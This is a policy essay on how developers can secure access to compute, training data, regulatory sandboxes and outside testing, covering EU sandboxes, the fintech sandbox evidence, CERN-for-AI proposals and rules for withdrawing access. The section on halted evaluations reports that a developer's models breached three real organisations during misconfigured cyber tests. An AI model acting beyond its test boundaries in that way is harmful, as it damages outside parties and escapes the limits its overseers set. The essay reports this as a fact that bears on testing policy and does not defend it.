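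Meta's reasons are harder to identify. "Legal uncertainties" could refer to copyright, but also to how officials would interpret the code's other promises. Politics may have mattered too, since Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In July 2026, Meta agreed to sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Reinisch (2026) announced for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. That agreement came just before the labelling duties became law, but the approach of fines didn't lead Meta to sign the earlier code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, listed Meta as a non-signatory three days before the Commission's powers began, and Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September.

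The Court of Justice might soon provide a better test of why xAI hasn't signed the copyright chapter. If the court rules that training is lawful and xAI then signs, uncertainty about copyright probably mattered more to xAI than its statement suggests. If xAI still refuses, the chapter's duties are the more likely reason. The test won't work if the court declines to answer the questions about training, as Szpunar advised it to do.

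### Permits for European health data

The European Health Data Space will give developers a different kind of right. Under an EU regulation adopted in 2025, companies and researchers can apply to use health records for approved purposes, which include training and testing AI for healthcare. A company that wants patient data will go through these steps:

1. It applies to a public health data access body, explaining which data it needs and why.
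2. The body has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take another three if necessary.
3. If the body grants a permit, hospitals and other data holders normally have up to three months to deliver the data. They can get three more in justified cases.
4. The body normally makes the data available within two months of receiving it.
5. The company works on the data inside a secure computing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data.

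The normal time limits add up to eight months, or 14 with both extensions, which is far slower than downloading a public dataset. But a permit can last up to ten years, and the body can renew it once. Patients can opt out, though this does not affect permits the body has already granted. A company with a permit therefore has a much clearer right to use the data than one that relies on a copyright exception.

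However, the company doesn't keep the data, so its access could again be interrupted. If the access body revokes the permit because of a breach, the company loses both the data and the right to use it. It may also be unsure whether it can take out its trained model, because a model can memorise patient records just as it can memorise song lyrics. The company could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still be unable to use the model it built.

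Uptake can't be measured yet, because the rules for reusing most types of health data don't apply until March 2029, and those for some types, such as genomic data, start in 2031. Finland has run a national permit system through an authority called Findata since 2020. That system's record is a poor guide to demand from AI developers, because the original Finnish law generally allowed companies only aggregated statistics for product development, and these are little use for training a model on individual cases.

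## Testing facilities and regulatory sandboxes

A health data permit lets a company work on other people's data, whereas in a testing programme outsiders examine the company's own product. If the programme closes, the company keeps its model but can't take back what it has already disclosed.

The company may gain a lot from taking part. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge that few companies have, for instance about weapons. Problems are cheaper to fix before release than after customers start using a model. In a programme run by a regulator, officials explain how they would apply the law, and may promise not to fine a company that follows their advice.

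In return, the company lets outsiders use an unreleased model, sometimes without its normal safeguards, and may have to explain how it built the model and where it fails. A leak could help a competitor or an attacker. The company cannot take back what it has disclosed, so joining carries this risk even when the programme is free.

### Admission to an AI Act sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set one up or join another country's, but companies choose whether to apply.

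EU governments have been slow to set up regulatory sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had announced no plans. The original deadline for having one running was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved it to 2 August 2027.

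The amendments also postponed the Act's first duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027. A regulator has three months to answer a sandbox application, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applies at once may not hear back until a month before the duties begin.

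The Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). Newmoney's *ΕΕ* reports that companies can enter only systems that are not yet on the market or that they have substantially changed. Small companies and startups get priority and pay nothing for the support.

An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)* (2025), describes in more detail how regulators might choose between applicants. They would consider whether the company needs help with a specific legal problem, what the regulator could learn, how the project serves the public, and how mature and innovative the product is. Rejected applicants could appeal, and larger companies might pay a fee based on the regulator's costs.

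These sandboxes are for unreleased AI systems at any stage of development, while the Code of Practice covers the general-purpose models that companies build many of those systems on. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it doesn't have to. A frontier developer could in principle bring its chatbot there, though smaller companies would have priority.

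### The plan, the exit report and the limits on fines

Once admitted, the company agrees a plan with the regulator. Under the Commission's draft, the plan would list the project's aims, the legal requirements it will examine, the safeguards and an end date. Either side could propose changes, but both would have to agree to them. On paper, this gives the company better protection against hold-up than CINECA's users have.

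The regulator can still suspend a test or remove a company from the sandbox, temporarily or permanently, if testing reveals a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can effectively reduce. The draft would also let it do this when a company breaks the agreed plan. Both grounds concern the product or the company's conduct, so a compliant company has less to fear from them than from a general power to withdraw access.

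At the end of a sandbox, the company receives a report on the tests and their results, and can ask for written proof of what it completed. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, regulators and the bodies that certify products must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. But under the Commission's draft, completing a sandbox neither approves the product for sale nor creates a presumption that it complies with the law, so a company could follow all the advice and still fail its later assessment.

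Authorities can't fine a sandbox participant for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox's plan and terms and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance.

This protection from fines may be worth little to a small company. The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and smaller companies face the lower of the two. A startup with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €300,000. If it expected a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the protection would be worth €30,000 to it, and a three-month delay to its launch could easily cost more.

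The company also remains liable to anyone its tests harm, and damages are not capped the way fines are. A developer of medical software, for example, could follow the regulator's advice exactly and still have to compensate an injured patient.

Confidentiality is also conditional. The regulator can publish the exit report, and the Commission can read it, only if the company agrees. But the draft would let the regulator publish key findings that are not confidential, and would presume that information can be disclosed unless the plan marks it as confidential. A company would therefore have to decide what to protect before it knew the test results.

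In December 2026, EU governments agreed a non-binding recommendation that sets broader principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that it asks countries to set clear conditions on liability, confidential information and how products move from the sandbox to the market.

### Applications to the Spanish sandbox

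Spain's sandbox provides the only application figures so far. It received 44 applications, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026), and Marcelin reports that it hosted 12 high-risk systems. The programme trained participants in their legal duties, helped them adapt their systems, and checked whether they complied. It closed in June 2026 after spending about €4.3 million, or roughly €360,000 per system.

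The sandbox received more than three applications for every system it hosted, which suggests that some companies wanted this help before the duties applied to them. Applying carried little risk for them. The figures don't include companies that considered the sandbox but didn't apply, so they can't show whether worries about disclosure or limited legal protection kept any away.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists attracting providers, building regulators' capacity and coordinating regulators as the three main challenges. Attracting providers can conflict with the other two. Participation in any country's sandbox has the same legal effect across the EU, which makes it more useful to companies but also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient regulator. Marcelin warns that this could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

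### What the British fintech sandbox changed

The best measurements of a sandbox's effects come from finance. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the world's first regulatory sandbox, for companies developing new financial technology (fintech). Participants got restricted authorisation to try a product on a limited number of customers for six months, and a case officer to help them with the rules.

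*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five cohorts, 118 companies that entered between November 2016 and April 2019. It compared companies that had already entered with companies that the FCA would admit later. The FCA selected applicants that it considered innovative, so a simple comparison with other fintech companies would be misleading. The first cohort, for example, had finished its tests before the fourth entered in July 2018, so the researchers could use the fourth to estimate how similar companies raised money without the sandbox.

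After a company entered a regulatory sandbox, the capital it raised over the next two years increased by about 15% relative to later entrants. The increase was almost the same relative to companies of similar age, industry and location that never entered. The probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the version of the study published in the *Review of Finance*, also found that participants were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

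The cohort comparison removes much of the selection bias, but not all of it, because a company might apply just when it is ready to grow and would soon have raised money anyway. However, the researchers found that earlier and later entrants had similar funding trends before entry, and that the date of entry was unrelated to companies' observable characteristics.

It's harder to say how much of the increase came from legal certainty. Most of the increase happened in the first two quarters after entry, when many companies would still have been testing their products. Investors were probably responding in part to the FCA's decision to admit a company, which they could take as a sign of quality. Younger and smaller companies, which investors usually know less about, benefited most.

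Legal help seems to have mattered too, because companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. But this finding doesn't show whether companies benefited from greater certainty or from cheaper advice, since a case officer might save a startup the cost of a lawyer without making the regulator's eventual decision more predictable.

The 15% figure also may not mean that total investment in fintech rose. The result held after the researchers accounted for changes in how much each investor was putting into the market, so some investors may have moved money to sandbox companies from other companies.

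Even if all the extra capital came from greater certainty, the study would be evidence about investment, not participation, because every company in the main comparison entered the sandbox at some point. The effect also might not carry over to a frontier AI laboratory. Investors know far more about such a laboratory than about a new fintech startup, and the laboratory doesn't need a financial regulator's authorisation to try a product on customers.

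### Voluntary tests of frontier models

Frontier developers have mostly given outside testers access through voluntary agreements. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading AI companies accepted that governments should have a role in testing their models before release, but they did not settle which models the UK's AI Security Institute would receive or when. The following April, Politico reported that the institute had not been able to test most of the leading companies' models before release.

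In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced more specific agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models before and after release, and work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources for the tests.

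The American arrangement survived a change of government. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but that September both companies said they were still working with it. OpenAI reported that the centre had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. A developer can keep the benefit of finding such flaws early even if the agreement later ends.

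In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

| Arrangement | Promised to the developer | Promised to the regulator or evaluator | Not promised |
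|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act sandbox | A timely decision on admission, guidance, an exit report and conditional protection from fines | Supervision and the power to suspend tests | Approval of the product or protection from claims for damages |
| Agreements with the US institute | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Access to major new models before and after release | A minimum testing period or a power to delay release |
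| Embedded evaluators | No government benefit in exchange | A place inside the company | A legal right to stay if the company changes its mind |

The two companies made these pledges without a promise of compute, data or legal protection, which suggests that guaranteeing these benefits isn't always necessary to get a leading laboratory to accept outside scrutiny. They may have wanted to reassure the public or influence future regulation. But a public pledge requires little of a company until evaluators arrive, and the company can limit what they see. Contracts guaranteeing evaluators access to particular models and the freedom to publish their findings would be better evidence of participation.

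Voluntary testing also avoids much of the risk of hold-up, because the developer can release its model without waiting for the tester. If the law required an outside test before release, the developer would depend on the tester's timetable. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a week and the only approved tester was six weeks behind. The developer would lose $60 million in revenue even if the test were free and the model passed. A developer might reasonably accept voluntary tests but oppose a compulsory regime with too few testers.

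### When a developer stops the tests

In 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems, and later resumed them. It described the halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. According to Anadolu Agency, the company had disclosed a month earlier that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

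Here the developer, Anthropic, withdrew access, and the outside evaluators had to wait. They could have lost time they had set aside for the work, as a developer can when a computing centre shuts down. During the halt, Anthropic went without outside findings about a capability that had already caused harm. If a halt like this overlaps with a release, the developer must either delay the model or release it with less outside testing.

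A stronger legal right to test wouldn't have made it safe to continue. When an evaluation can damage systems outside the test, someone has to be able to stop it quickly, even if both sides have kept to their agreement. But the evaluators' access is more secure if the agreement requires the developer to explain the halt and sets out what must be fixed before tests resume. Otherwise, a developer could use a real security problem as an excuse to keep evaluators away after fixing it.

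## Ways to guarantee access

Like outside evaluators, users of shared compute and data need agreements that cover what happens when access fails. A provider may promise more machines than it has, lose its funding, or license a book it doesn't hold the rights to. Governments and companies could offer such agreements in several ways, but have tried only some of them in computing.

| Design | The promise | Uncertainty it reduces | Use so far |
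|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year capacity contract | A provider delivers a stated amount or pays compensation | How long access lasts, and at what price | Common in commercial clouds, though compensation is limited |
| Contribution share | Each funder gets a fraction of the capacity | How much a funder will get | European supercomputers |
| Reserved tier | A provider keeps some capacity for small developers | Whether a small developer gets in | Public computing centres |
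| Tradable allocation | A holder may sell or lend its time | Whether it can recover its money if plans change | Limited resale in commercial clouds |
| Neutral reserve | An independent body supplies members that lose access | Interruptions | No known standing reserve for computing |
| Collective data licence | One organisation gives permission for many works | Permission and price | Early schemes, mainly in music |
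| Liability protection | A state or company limits or pays later claims | The size of later losses | AI companies offer it to some customers |

### Contracts that pay for missed capacity

In a multi-year capacity contract, a provider promises a stated amount of computing time at an agreed price and pays compensation if it doesn't deliver. The contract also partly protects the developer against hold-up, as long as it counts a move down the queue as a failure to deliver.

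The compensation has to cover the cost of buying the same compute elsewhere. Suppose a developer has paid for a million chip-hours at €2 each, and the provider cancels when the market price is €3. Replacing them would cost €3 million, so the provider should refund the €2 million and pay another €1 million. Commercial clouds that sell reserved capacity usually offer only a credit against the bill when they fail to deliver it. In this example, a 10% credit would be worth €200,000.

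Even with full compensation, a developer may not be able to train its model on time, because in a general shortage there may be no other cluster large enough to rent. A developer with a release date therefore also needs priority over the provider's other customers.

Another problem with long contracts is that the hardware ages. If computing time loses 40% of its value each year, as in the earlier examples, an hour on the same machine is worth only 13% as much in the fifth year as in the first. A developer still locked into paying €2 an hour would be getting about 26 cents' worth of computing. The contract could lower the price each year, or guarantee an amount of computing work instead of hours on a particular chip. The second option gives the developer more security, but the provider must pay for upgrades and will charge more at the start.

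A contract protects only the parties to it. Startups that use the public share of a gigafactory's time, for example, will have no contract with the builder. If a site fails to deliver, any compensation will go to the public buyers unless they agree to pass it on to the startups. *The AI Gigafactory* quotes a researcher named Ducuing, who thinks contracts and investment mechanisms are poorly suited to shaping access deliberately. The startups' lack of protection may be one reason to take that view seriously.

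### Shares for those who pay

Funders of a shared machine can divide its time according to what each has paid. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, half the time belongs to EuroHPC JU, and the countries that helped pay for it divide the rest according to their contributions. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the legal basis for Europe's shared machines, has separate articles on allocating the EU's share and on its commercial use.

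EU officials have considered a similar rule for the gigafactories. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI industrial facilities envisage treating compute access as currency*, reported on non-public documents that described computing access as a strategic currency. Investors might, for example, receive computing time in proportion to their initial investment. The documents also included guaranteed access for startups, small companies and European projects to build open frontier models. Under the tender that followed, public buyers get computing time through purchase contracts, but private investors in a consortium could still divide the remaining capacity in proportion to their investment.

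A share entitles an investor to a fraction of a facility's computing time, but the amount still depends on how well the facility runs. If a tenth of the machines break down, every investor loses a tenth of its computing time. Computing time is also a poor currency in one respect, because nobody can save an unused chip-hour for next year.

Shares based on past spending can also discourage new members. Suppose the founders of a facility spend 1,000 on 100 units of capacity. By the time others want to join, the same performance costs half as much, and the newcomers spend 500 on another 100 units. If shares depend on total spending, the founders get 133 of the 200 units and the newcomers get 67, although they paid for 100. The newcomers would get more capacity by building their own facility. Counting the founders' old spending at half its original value would give each group 100 units.

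CERN, the physics laboratory, largely separates access from funding. Member states contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. Scientists get access by proposing experiments, and many come from non-member countries. In 2021, 11,175 scientists used CERN's facilities, of whom 6,642 came from member states and 1,757 from the United States, which was an observer.

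States therefore don't have to join CERN for their scientists to have access. Membership gives them a vote, makes their citizens eligible for staff jobs and helps their companies win contracts. The United States did not join but agreed in 1997 to contribute $531 million to building the Large Hadron Collider. This openness may be harder to copy in AI, because developers can't share the same chip-hour the way thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions.

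### The "CERN for AI" proposals

The most detailed plan for a joint AI facility comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. In 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed a European institution that would research trustworthy AI and train its own frontier models. It would have about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on no more than five campuses. They put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with this breakdown:

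| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The staff estimate is based on 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 each a year. Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips a project would need to compete with the leading companies by 2026, so a project starting now would probably need more computing power.

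Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, turned this into an institutional design. EU and other European Economic Area countries would found it with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Their plan offers members and companies different rights:

- Full members would pay substantially more than partial members. They would get votes and access to the most sensitive research.
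- Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work.
- Private partners would advise the institution but not control it. A company could fund a particular programme in return for some of the intellectual property, or license models.
- Outside companies could rent computing capacity when the institution had more than it needed.

Countries' votes would depend partly on how much they invested. Major changes could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders. This would make the founders' access more secure, since later members could not outvote them and rewrite the terms. But it would give later members less influence, which might matter to a country deciding whether to join.

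A founding country would know how much influence it had, but not how much computing time its researchers would get. Juijn and colleagues envisage three to ten research programmes, with the institution's leaders dividing the compute among them. In a shortage, they would have to choose between programmes. Companies renting spare capacity would presumably lose it first. The plan therefore offers little security to a developer that wants a fixed number of chips for its own product.

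Partial members and private partners might also lose access to a project without breaking any rule, because the institution would move its most sensitive work behind stricter security as models become more dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a governance plan that specifies beforehand which advances in AI would trigger tighter controls. Partners could still lose access, but they could anticipate it and invest accordingly.

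### Sharing the benefits and paying for renewal

Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, describe a shareholder system that would pay members dividends from commercial models and give participating countries and companies access to datasets and research. Juijn and colleagues want the system to favour smaller countries while still encouraging larger ones to invest more, but they don't give a formula for this.

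Dividends might persuade a government to join, but they depend on the institution earning money. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to release its early models openly, so countries that stayed out could use them too. It would sell licences for riskier models to qualified companies. If a model were too dangerous to license, the institution would keep it on its own machines and sell access over the internet. A country has more reason to join once the institution stops giving models away, but nobody knows when that will be.

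A research programme that began on the first day would also outlast its original funding and chips. The cost estimate covers three years and Petropoulos and colleagues expect AI chips to last about four, but they want programmes to run for five to seven. Replacing the chips and connections every four years at the same price would cost an average of €4.5 billion a year. Staff, energy and other operations would bring the annual total to about €6.8 billion, even without expansion.

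Petropoulos and colleagues recommend secure funding at the start and long-term commitments after that. They point to CERN, whose founding countries could not withdraw for at least seven years. A seven-year commitment would cover a full programme, but governments would have to accept it before knowing whether the institution worked.

Elected governments usually can't stop their successors from cutting a budget. They can make a funding promise more secure by setting money aside at the start, or by agreeing to pay the institution if they withdraw early. Juijn and colleagues also suggest joint borrowing by EU countries, which raised more than €700 billion this way during the pandemic. The institution would then have the money before a later parliament could cancel the funding, though that parliament would still have to repay the debt. Without such protection, a long programme would have the same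 weakness as the second phase of the gigafactories.

The choice of legal form involves a similar compromise. CERN rests on a treaty between states, which takes years to negotiate. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a joint undertaking, a partnership that the EU creates by regulation, because one such undertaking, EuroHPC JU, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But the EU can amend a regulation more easily than states can renegotiate a treaty, so the faster option may offer members less security.

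Juijn and colleagues expect that if the research fails, renting the chips to companies and academics would recover most of the infrastructure spending. That may be too optimistic, because Europe has only one leading AI laboratory, Mistral, according to reframeTech, a Bertelsmann Stiftung project. Delay would also be expensive, because at the earlier rate of 40% a year, €18 billion worth of chips and connections would lose €7.2 billion of their value in the first year.

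In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, says he wants companies and countries to develop highly secure data centres together before they pool their work on frontier models. Companies might share a site, with the government supplying power and physical security, but each would have its own chips.

That arrangement would make a company's access much more secure, because the company wouldn't compete with the other members for chips. It would still depend on the government for electricity and protection, so some risk of hold-up would remain. Brundage hopes companies would join partly to avoid stricter regulation or nationalisation, and countries would join partly to share the benefits of AI. He leaves open how they would divide commercial rights, which a company would probably want to settle before moving its most valuable models to a shared site.

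Nobody has built any of these institutions. CFG's reports give a realistic idea of their cost and structure, but no evidence that companies would join on these terms.

### Time reserved for small developers

When the largest investors get the most computing time, small developers may get none. A reserved tier prevents this by setting some capacity aside for them. EuroHPC JU does this through its schemes for startups and small companies.

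The gigafactories will have a similar arrangement. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) explains that the EU can now own a share of the sites' computing time and redistribute it to European startups. The regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, mentions small companies, startups and scale-ups alongside researchers. A Council of the EU note says the regulation also clarifies the conditions and duration of their access. According to BILL, a legislative tracker, certain small companies and scale-ups will get free access.

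These rules make a small developer more likely to get some computing time, but they don't guarantee that it will get enough. *The European Union’s AI Factories*, a paper from interface, finds that the existing sites suit research and training medium-sized models but are not enough to boost commercial AI at scale across the EU. A reserved tier can also provide too little time if too many companies qualify for it.

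Reserved time can also stand idle if too few small developers apply. The operator can avoid this by renting out unused time day to day, as long as small developers can reclaim it at short notice. This works best for jobs that can stop and restart, so the operator would have to offer the temporary users a discount.

A successful startup may outgrow the tier and then face the full commercial price just as it needs more compute. Phasing out the discount over two or three years would be safer than ending it suddenly, and would give the company less reason to appear smaller than it is.

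### A shortage of 20 units

Suppose a facility has 100 units of capacity but has promised 120. It has promised 50 to each of two large members and the other 20 to small developers, including a startup that needs its 6 units to train a model in ten weeks.

The facility has 100 units of computing time and a sensible reason to promise more. If members use 80% of their allocations on average, promising 120 units leads to the use of 96, while promising only 100 would leave 20 idle. This time, however, all members want their full allocations at once, so the facility is 20 units short.

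| Rule | Two large members together | All small developers together | The startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional cuts | 83.3 | 16.7 | 5 |
| Small developers first | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| Large investors first | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional cuts, then trading | Depends on what they buy and sell | Depends on what they buy and sell | 5, and it can buy or sell |

Under proportional cuts, the startup gets five of the six units it expected. If the model can be trained on fewer chips, training takes 12 weeks instead of 10, which is a nuisance. But if the model needs all six units at once, the startup can't train it at all.

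If small developers come first, the startup finishes on time. Each large member gets 40 units instead of the 41.7 it would get under proportional cuts, a fairly small loss in exchange for protecting every small developer. The loss would grow with the size of the small-developer tier. If small developers held half of the 120 promises, the large members together would get only 40 of their 60 units.

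The order in which the facility serves its users matters more than whether a contract promises them "priority". If the facility serves its biggest investors first, they take all 100 units and the startup gets nothing.

With tradable allocations, the startup begins with 5 units after the proportional cut. Suppose the shortage raises the price of a unit from the 10 it paid to 18. If each unit is worth 15 to the startup, it can sell all five for 90 and make 15 more than it would by using them, but it then trains no model that month. If it badly needs the sixth unit and has the money, it can buy one for 18.

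A contract could require the facility to compensate the startup in full for the missing unit, by refunding the 10 it paid and adding another 8 so that it could buy a replacement. Under such a contract, proportional cuts and trading would leave the startup almost as well off as a reserved tier would, as long as someone was willing to sell. A startup that got its time free would need the full 18 in compensation, which few public providers are likely to offer.

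### Trading without hoarding

A long commitment is less risky if a developer can trade its access, because it can then recover some of its costs when its plans change. Limited forms of trading already exist, though not for Fast Lane users. Amazon lets certain cloud customers resell unused reservations, and researchers in the American ACCESS programme can exchange credits for time on different supercomputers.

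A large company could abuse a market like this by buying computing time to keep it from its competitors. A limit on how much one company can hold would help, as would a rule that developers lose time they don't use. Some American supercomputing centres already take back part of an award when a project falls far behind schedule.

But a strict use-it-or-lose-it rule would encourage developers to run pointless jobs, much as the Ghanaian farmers had to keep planting to protect their land. A better rule would take back only the unused hours. For example, a developer with 10 units that needed only 6 this month would return the other 4, receive part of what another user paid for them, and have all 10 again next month.

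Early members could still profit unfairly. If they got permanent allocations for free and a shortage later drove up the price, newcomers would have to pay them for access, as new fishers have to buy quotas from existing holders. Allocations that expire when the facility replaces its hardware would limit this advantage. The facility could then allocate time on the new machines, giving earlier users first claim on only part of it.

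A governed regime also has to hold anyone who buys compute from a member to the same conditions as the member. Otherwise, a company could refuse safety tests and then buy computing time from a member that had accepted them. The regime would also need a record of each sale. These requirements would leave fewer possible buyers, so a member might struggle to sell its allocation when it most needed the money.

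### A reserve for members that lose access

An independent body could reserve computing capacity for compliant members who lose their normal supply, to use while they look for a new provider. Members might each contribute 5% of their machines, and the body would decide who qualified for help. The closest example in computing is probably the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, in which the American government, companies and universities offered computing time in 2020 for research on the virus. It responded to one emergency and did not insure developers against losing access.

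Unused chips lose value quickly, whereas uranium can be stored for years, so a compute reserve would work better as a right to take over machines that other people normally use than as a stockpile. Suppose a facility keeps 10 of its 100 units for emergencies and normally charges 10 per unit. Leaving them idle would cost it 100 in lost income. If it rented them at 6 per unit to customers who agreed to leave at short notice, the reserve would cost it only 40, or 4% of its full-capacity income.

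A reserve of 10 units could replace all of the startup's 6, but only a fifth of a large member's 50. It would therefore do more to reassure small developers than frontier laboratories. The reserve would also need machines in several countries, because otherwise the same export ban or power failure could cut off both a member's normal supply and its backup.

The body would need clear rules on eligibility. Unlike the IAEA's fuel bank, it could keep supplying a member during a dispute, but this would be dangerous if the dispute concerned an unsafe model. As a compromise, it could let a developer keep running existing services until the dispute was resolved, but not train anything new.

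The developer's software would also have to work on the reserve machines. Members might need to test this in advance, as companies test backup systems, and get permission to move any restricted data.

### Collective licences for training data

Developers usually struggle to get permission to use data, not to find it. Under a collective licence, a collecting society lets developers use its members' works for a standard fee, then divides the money among the members. Developers know the price and don't have to negotiate with thousands of owners. In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM launched a licence for AI training, and other societies are developing their own.

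The licence should also specify what happens when it ends. A developer might reasonably agree to stop copying new works, but it would need the right to keep using a model it had already trained. Without that right, the licensor could demand a much higher fee at renewal, because retraining the model would cost the developer even more.

A collecting society normally needs copyright owners' permission to license their works. Some countries, particularly in the Nordic region, allow extended licences that also cover owners who haven't joined the society, unless they opt out. These licences let developers use more works, but owners may object to a society licensing their works without their permission.

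Gaps in coverage can leave a developer with most of its original risk. The earlier project was worth 50.6 when it had a one-in-five chance of owing 500 for its data after five years. A licence costing 12 a year would raise that to 67.2 if it removed all the risk, but only to 51.7 if uncovered works still left a 5% chance of owing 500. The startup would be less likely to face the claim, but if it did, it would lose 243.3, compared with 197.8 without a licence, because it would also have paid the fees.

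Fees can also favour large companies. A fixed charge of €1 million would mean little to a frontier laboratory but could exclude a startup. A fee set as a share of revenue would be easier for the startup to afford, although the society would have to check what each developer earned from its models.

### Protection from later claims

A state could also cap what developers owe if a court later rules their training unlawful. In the same example, a cap of 100 would make the project worth 100.3 without a licence. A developer that lost in court would still come out 50.6 ahead, so a startup could take the risk without facing bankruptcy.

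If the real harm was 500, copyright owners would bear the 400 above the limit unless someone else compensated them. Developers could pay into a common fund to cover such losses, as some industries do for accidents. A fair scheme would also exclude companies that knowingly used pirated copies or ignored valid opt-outs, since protecting them would reward conduct the scheme was meant to discourage.

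Contracts can provide narrower protection. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend some business customers against copyright claims over what their AI tools produce. This helps companies that use those tools, but not a startup training its own model. A dataset seller could make a similar promise to developers, though it would be worth little if the seller couldn't afford to pay.

Protection from liability could attract frontier laboratories that have little use for a regime's compute, since a copyright dispute can cost as much as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A government might limit liability for laboratories that accept independent safety tests. The Code of Practice doesn't protect signatories from copyright owners' claims, so we can't tell from its list of signatories how many more developers would join if it did. A government's protection would also apply only in its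 own jurisdiction, so a company that sold its model abroad could still face claims in foreign courts.

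## Rules for withdrawing access

All of these guarantees need an exception for participants that break the rules. A regime can't use access to enforce safety obligations unless it can withdraw that access, but developers have little reason to rely on access that the regime can withdraw at will. The usual solution is to guarantee access for as long as the participant complies.

The firm in the earlier worked example spends 100 to join, gets 60 a year from its access and pays 25 a year to comply. Suppose it could secretly skip compliance and save the 25, and that losing access is the only penalty. Over five years, its choices are worth:

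| When the regime withdraws access | Yearly chance of losing access if the firm complies | If it cheats | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | +32.7 | +127.4 |
| At will | 20% | 20% | −25.7 | +27.4 |
| After a proven breach | 2% | 30% | +25.4 | −6.0 |

If the regime withdraws access at will, the firm joins only if it plans to cheat. The firm does better by complying if the regime withdraws access only for proven breaches, even though a firm that cheats has a 70% chance of getting away with it each year. Accepting weaker evidence might catch more cheating, but if it raised a compliant firm's risk of losing access to 10% a year, the firm would gain nothing by joining.

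### Cloud companies as enforcers

The idea of enforcing AI rules through cloud companies comes largely from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They note that airlines already check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some, and that banks must act against illicit payments. A cloud company could similarly refuse to rent out enough chips for a large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government. If the developer later broke a rule, the company could stop one job, reduce the number of chips, impose a fine or close the account.

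Cloud companies routinely close accounts. Penalizing a customer by acting against a single model is harder than closing the whole account, and Heim and colleagues judged that a provider couldn't target one model without looking at the customer's code or data.

American law gave the government little power to order that access be withdrawn as a penalty. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the government could make cloud companies restrict foreign customers with a record of using their services for cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that it might later misuse, and the order's enforcement powers didn't cover American developers. The emergency powers behind the order applied only to dealings with foreigners, and only during a declared national emergency. Trump has since revoked the order, and the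 chip rule of November 2026 doesn't enforce safety rules on developers.

Heim and colleagues suggest adding safety rules to cloud companies' terms of service, which the companies can enforce without a new law. A private company could then stop a developer's work under a contract that gave the developer little chance to object.

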